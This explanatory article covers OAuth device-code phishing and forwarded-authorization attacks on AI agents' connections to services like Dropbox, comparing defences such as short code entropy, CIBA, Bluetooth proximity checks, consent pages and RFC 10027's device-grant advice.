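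An attacker can keep access even after the victim changes the password. In the Huntress case, which Help Net Security's *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations* (2026) describes, the attackers used the first tokens to register their own device with the victim's organization. That gave them another credential, which still worked after the password change. The organization has to delete the device to end the access.

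The damage also depends on what the provider lets such a token do. Huntress' *How OAuth 2.0 Device Code Phishing Works in Azure and Google* compares Microsoft's and Google's versions of the grant and argues that a provider's design can enable wide damage or prevent it. Kasselman and colleagues suggest issuing only narrow permissions through the device grant, which can limit the harm but doesn't stop the attack.

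### How hard a typed code is to guess

A typed code has to be short, so guessing is a more realistic danger than with the long identifiers in links. Let *N* be the number of possible codes, *m* the number pending at the moment, and *g* the number of guesses. If the codes are random and the result is small, the chance that at least one guess succeeds is about:

P ≈ g × m / N

The user code in *Security Considerations*, a page of the developer guide oauth.com, has eight characters, each from a set of 20. That gives 20⁸, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, possible codes (about 34.6 bits of entropy). If one code is pending, five guesses have about a one in five billion chance of finding it. For a six-digit code, which has only a million possible values, the chance is one in 200,000.

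For comparison, the sample session identifier in the draft by Würtele and colleagues is a random UUID, a standard format with 122 random bits. The table also shows what happens if Mallory can make 1,000 guesses a second for 15 minutes, or 900,000 guesses.

| Guesses | Codes pending | Six digits | Eight characters from 20 | 122 random bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.0005% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻³⁷ |
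| 5 | 10,000 | 5% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻³³ |
| 900,000 | 1 | 90% | 0.004% | 2 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 900,000 | 10,000 | Practically certain | 30% | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |

The number of pending codes matters in a device login because any of them will work for Mallory. At a large provider, thousands of people may be connecting devices at once. An eight-character code that looks very safe for one user can then fail almost a third of the time if the provider doesn't limit guesses.

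The provider can't cancel a particular request after five wrong guesses, because it can't tell which device a wrong code was meant for. It has to count errors by browser, account or network address. If it allows five per address and Mallory has 1,000 addresses, she gets 5,000 guesses, and with 10,000 codes pending she has about a 0.2% chance of guessing one. Attackers do have many addresses. In the Huntress case, they routed their logins through home internet connections and used no address against more than two victims. A limit per logged-in account is harder to get around if accounts are hard to create in bulk.

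The PIN in a chat app is easier to protect because the vault can check it against one request, so a guess can't succeed by matching someone else's pending PIN. The vault can also cancel the request after five failed attempts. Without that limit, Mallory could try all million six-digit PINs in under 17 minutes at 1,000 a second.

A correct guess is also more harmful in the chat app. If Mallory guesses Alice's user code in a device login, she can approve Alice's request only with her own account, which is interception. If she forwards a link and then guesses the PIN in Alice's browser, she gains access to Alice's Dropbox without having to ask Alice for anything.

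A longer code prevents guessing, but it doesn't stop Mallory from forwarding a valid code to a victim. Mallory can get one just by asking for it, as with an authorization link. Extra length may even help an attacker whose page copies the code to the clipboard, since the victim never has to type it.

Shortening a code's lifetime has a similar limit. It leaves less time for guessing and defeats attackers who send codes in advance, but the 2026 campaigns got around it by requesting the code only when the victim clicked.

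### Sending the request to a known phone

Mallory can forward a code because the request doesn't identify the person who should approve it. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, requires the application to identify that person at the start. The provider then contacts them directly, for example through an app on their phone.

A tutorial by Auth0, a company that provides login services, applies this to an agent that shops online. The agent's program takes Alice's identifier from her verified login and asks Auth0 to get her approval. Auth0 sends a notification to a phone Alice has already registered. The phone shows a message with the product and quantity, and the program polls until Alice approves or refuses. If Mallory asks the agent to buy something, the notification goes to Mallory's own phone, and she has no link or code to send to Alice.

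The protection depends on where the identifier comes from. If Mallory can enter Alice's name, the provider will send Mallory's request to Alice's phone. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who sends requests to a long list of bank customers, a few of whom approve. In another example, an attacker triggers repeated requests at night until a sleepy administrator approves one by mistake. A clear message on the phone helps, but Mallory can call Alice to prepare her for it, as with the PIN.

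CIBA also fits Alice's Dropbox request less well than it fits Auth0's shop. The shop and the agent use the same login service, so one identifier works for both. Dropbox would need an identifier for the Dropbox account to contact, but the application has only its own name for Alice. Asking users for their Dropbox address fails in the same way as asking for their GitHub names, because Mallory can enter Alice's. CIBA is therefore more useful inside a company with one login service, or for approving individual actions after a connection exists. Luo and colleagues note that few providers have adopted CIBA or the device grant for connecting tools.

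### Checking that the devices are close together

In a legitimate device login, Alice is usually near the screen that shows the code, whereas Mallory may be in another country. Kasselman and colleagues recommend using a proximity check to detect this difference wherever possible.

The weakest checks compare network addresses or estimated locations. They can reject honest users, because a TV on home Wi-Fi and a phone on a mobile network have different addresses. Attackers can also fake a location. Storm-2372 used internet connections in its targets' regions, and the attacker in the Teams booking case completed the login through a home connection in New Orleans.

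Short-range radio gives better evidence. In one method from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure logins, Alice uses her phone to scan a QR code on her computer, which must also receive a Bluetooth signal from the phone. If Mallory emails the QR code to Alice, the login fails because the signal from Alice's phone doesn't reach Mallory's computer. Kasselman and colleagues consider this the best protection for logins across devices. They suggest using it with the authorization-code flow and PKCE instead of the device grant.

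An agent on a remote server can't use this check directly, because the server isn't near the user. The check would have to involve the laptop Alice uses to control the agent. The check also doesn't replace user binding for ordinary authorization links. If Mallory forwards such a link to Alice, she opens it on her own computer with her phone beside it, so the check passes.

### Naming the requester on a consent page

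A token vault can also show Alice its own page after she returns from Dropbox. There she could see that her approval will connect her Dropbox to Mallory's account in a particular chat app, and choose whether to continue. This resembles Sakimura's 2009 suggestion, except that the vault, rather than the provider, displays the name. The page doesn't require a redirect to the conversation, and it gives Alice information missing from Dropbox's page.

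Luo and colleagues rate such a page as weaker than the PIN. The PIN requires an action in the right chat account, while the page requires only a click from someone who has just approved a similar request. The page must also show a name that Mallory can't choose freely, or she could call herself "Document verification". The page is most useful as an addition to the PIN, and it should appear before the vault exchanges the authorization code.

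In a device login, the provider can name the program but usually not the person running it. Since 2021, Microsoft's login page has prompted users to confirm that they are signing in to the app they expect. The 2025 and 2026 campaigns worked anyway, which suggests that naming the app isn't enough. Kasselman and colleagues advise that the page should also show who started the request and why, and make refusing at least as easy as approving. They cite a formal analysis of a related protocol, in which a sufficiently careful user can prevent the attack. But they warn that even trained users can find a good imitation practically indistinguishable from an honest request.

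### The IETF's guidance and what it means for agents

The IETF's steering group approved the cross-device guidance on February 24, 2026, according to the IESG's *Protocol Action* (2026). It appeared in August as RFC 10027, a Best Current Practice, so it is further along than the draft by Würtele and colleagues. That draft covers approvals that start and finish on one device, and refers readers to the cross-device work for the rest.

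RFC 10027 requires developers to assess the risks before they let users approve across devices, and to choose defences that fit those risks. It doesn't prescribe one defence for everyone. Its advice on the device grant is stricter:

- Use it only if the device or system can't support a better method.
- Avoid it for sensitive or business-critical data.
- Always add another defence, such as a proximity check or a list of registered devices.
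- Don't use it when the user approves on the same device that wants access.

The last rule affects many command-line agents. A programmer's agent often runs on a laptop with a browser, so it can use the authorization-code flow. The provider returns the code to an address on the machine running the browser, so if Mallory forwarded the link to Alice, the code would go to Alice's machine. An agent on a remote server can't receive that redirect, so its developer has a better reason to use the device grant. But mailboxes and company file stores hold sensitive data, and the guidance is to avoid the device grant for such data.

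RFC 10027 also suggests having the user log in on the requesting device before the provider issues a code. This keeps out strangers, but Mallory may be a legitimate user of the same application, so the service would still need user binding. A device that can handle a secure login may not need a typed code.

Organizations can act without waiting for developers. Microsoft advises its customers to block the device grant wherever they can and allow it only where they need it. Blocking the grant prevents the attack completely for the accounts covered, but also disables any command-line agent that relies on it. Training helps less, particularly when the attacker contacts employees outside work. In a campaign that began in May 2026, attackers called or messaged employees on their personal phones and persuaded some of them to enter a code, according to SC Media's *Microsoft warns of cloud storage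 attacks, financial fraud scams targeting customers*.

Luo and colleagues' long-term goal for chat apps is to remove the typed code. A chat app could accept a redirect addressed to a particular agent and report which account is logged in. The vault would then receive this information automatically, and Alice would have no PIN to give away. Slack, Telegram and the other chat companies would have to add this feature themselves, because neither the agent's developer nor the vault can change their apps.
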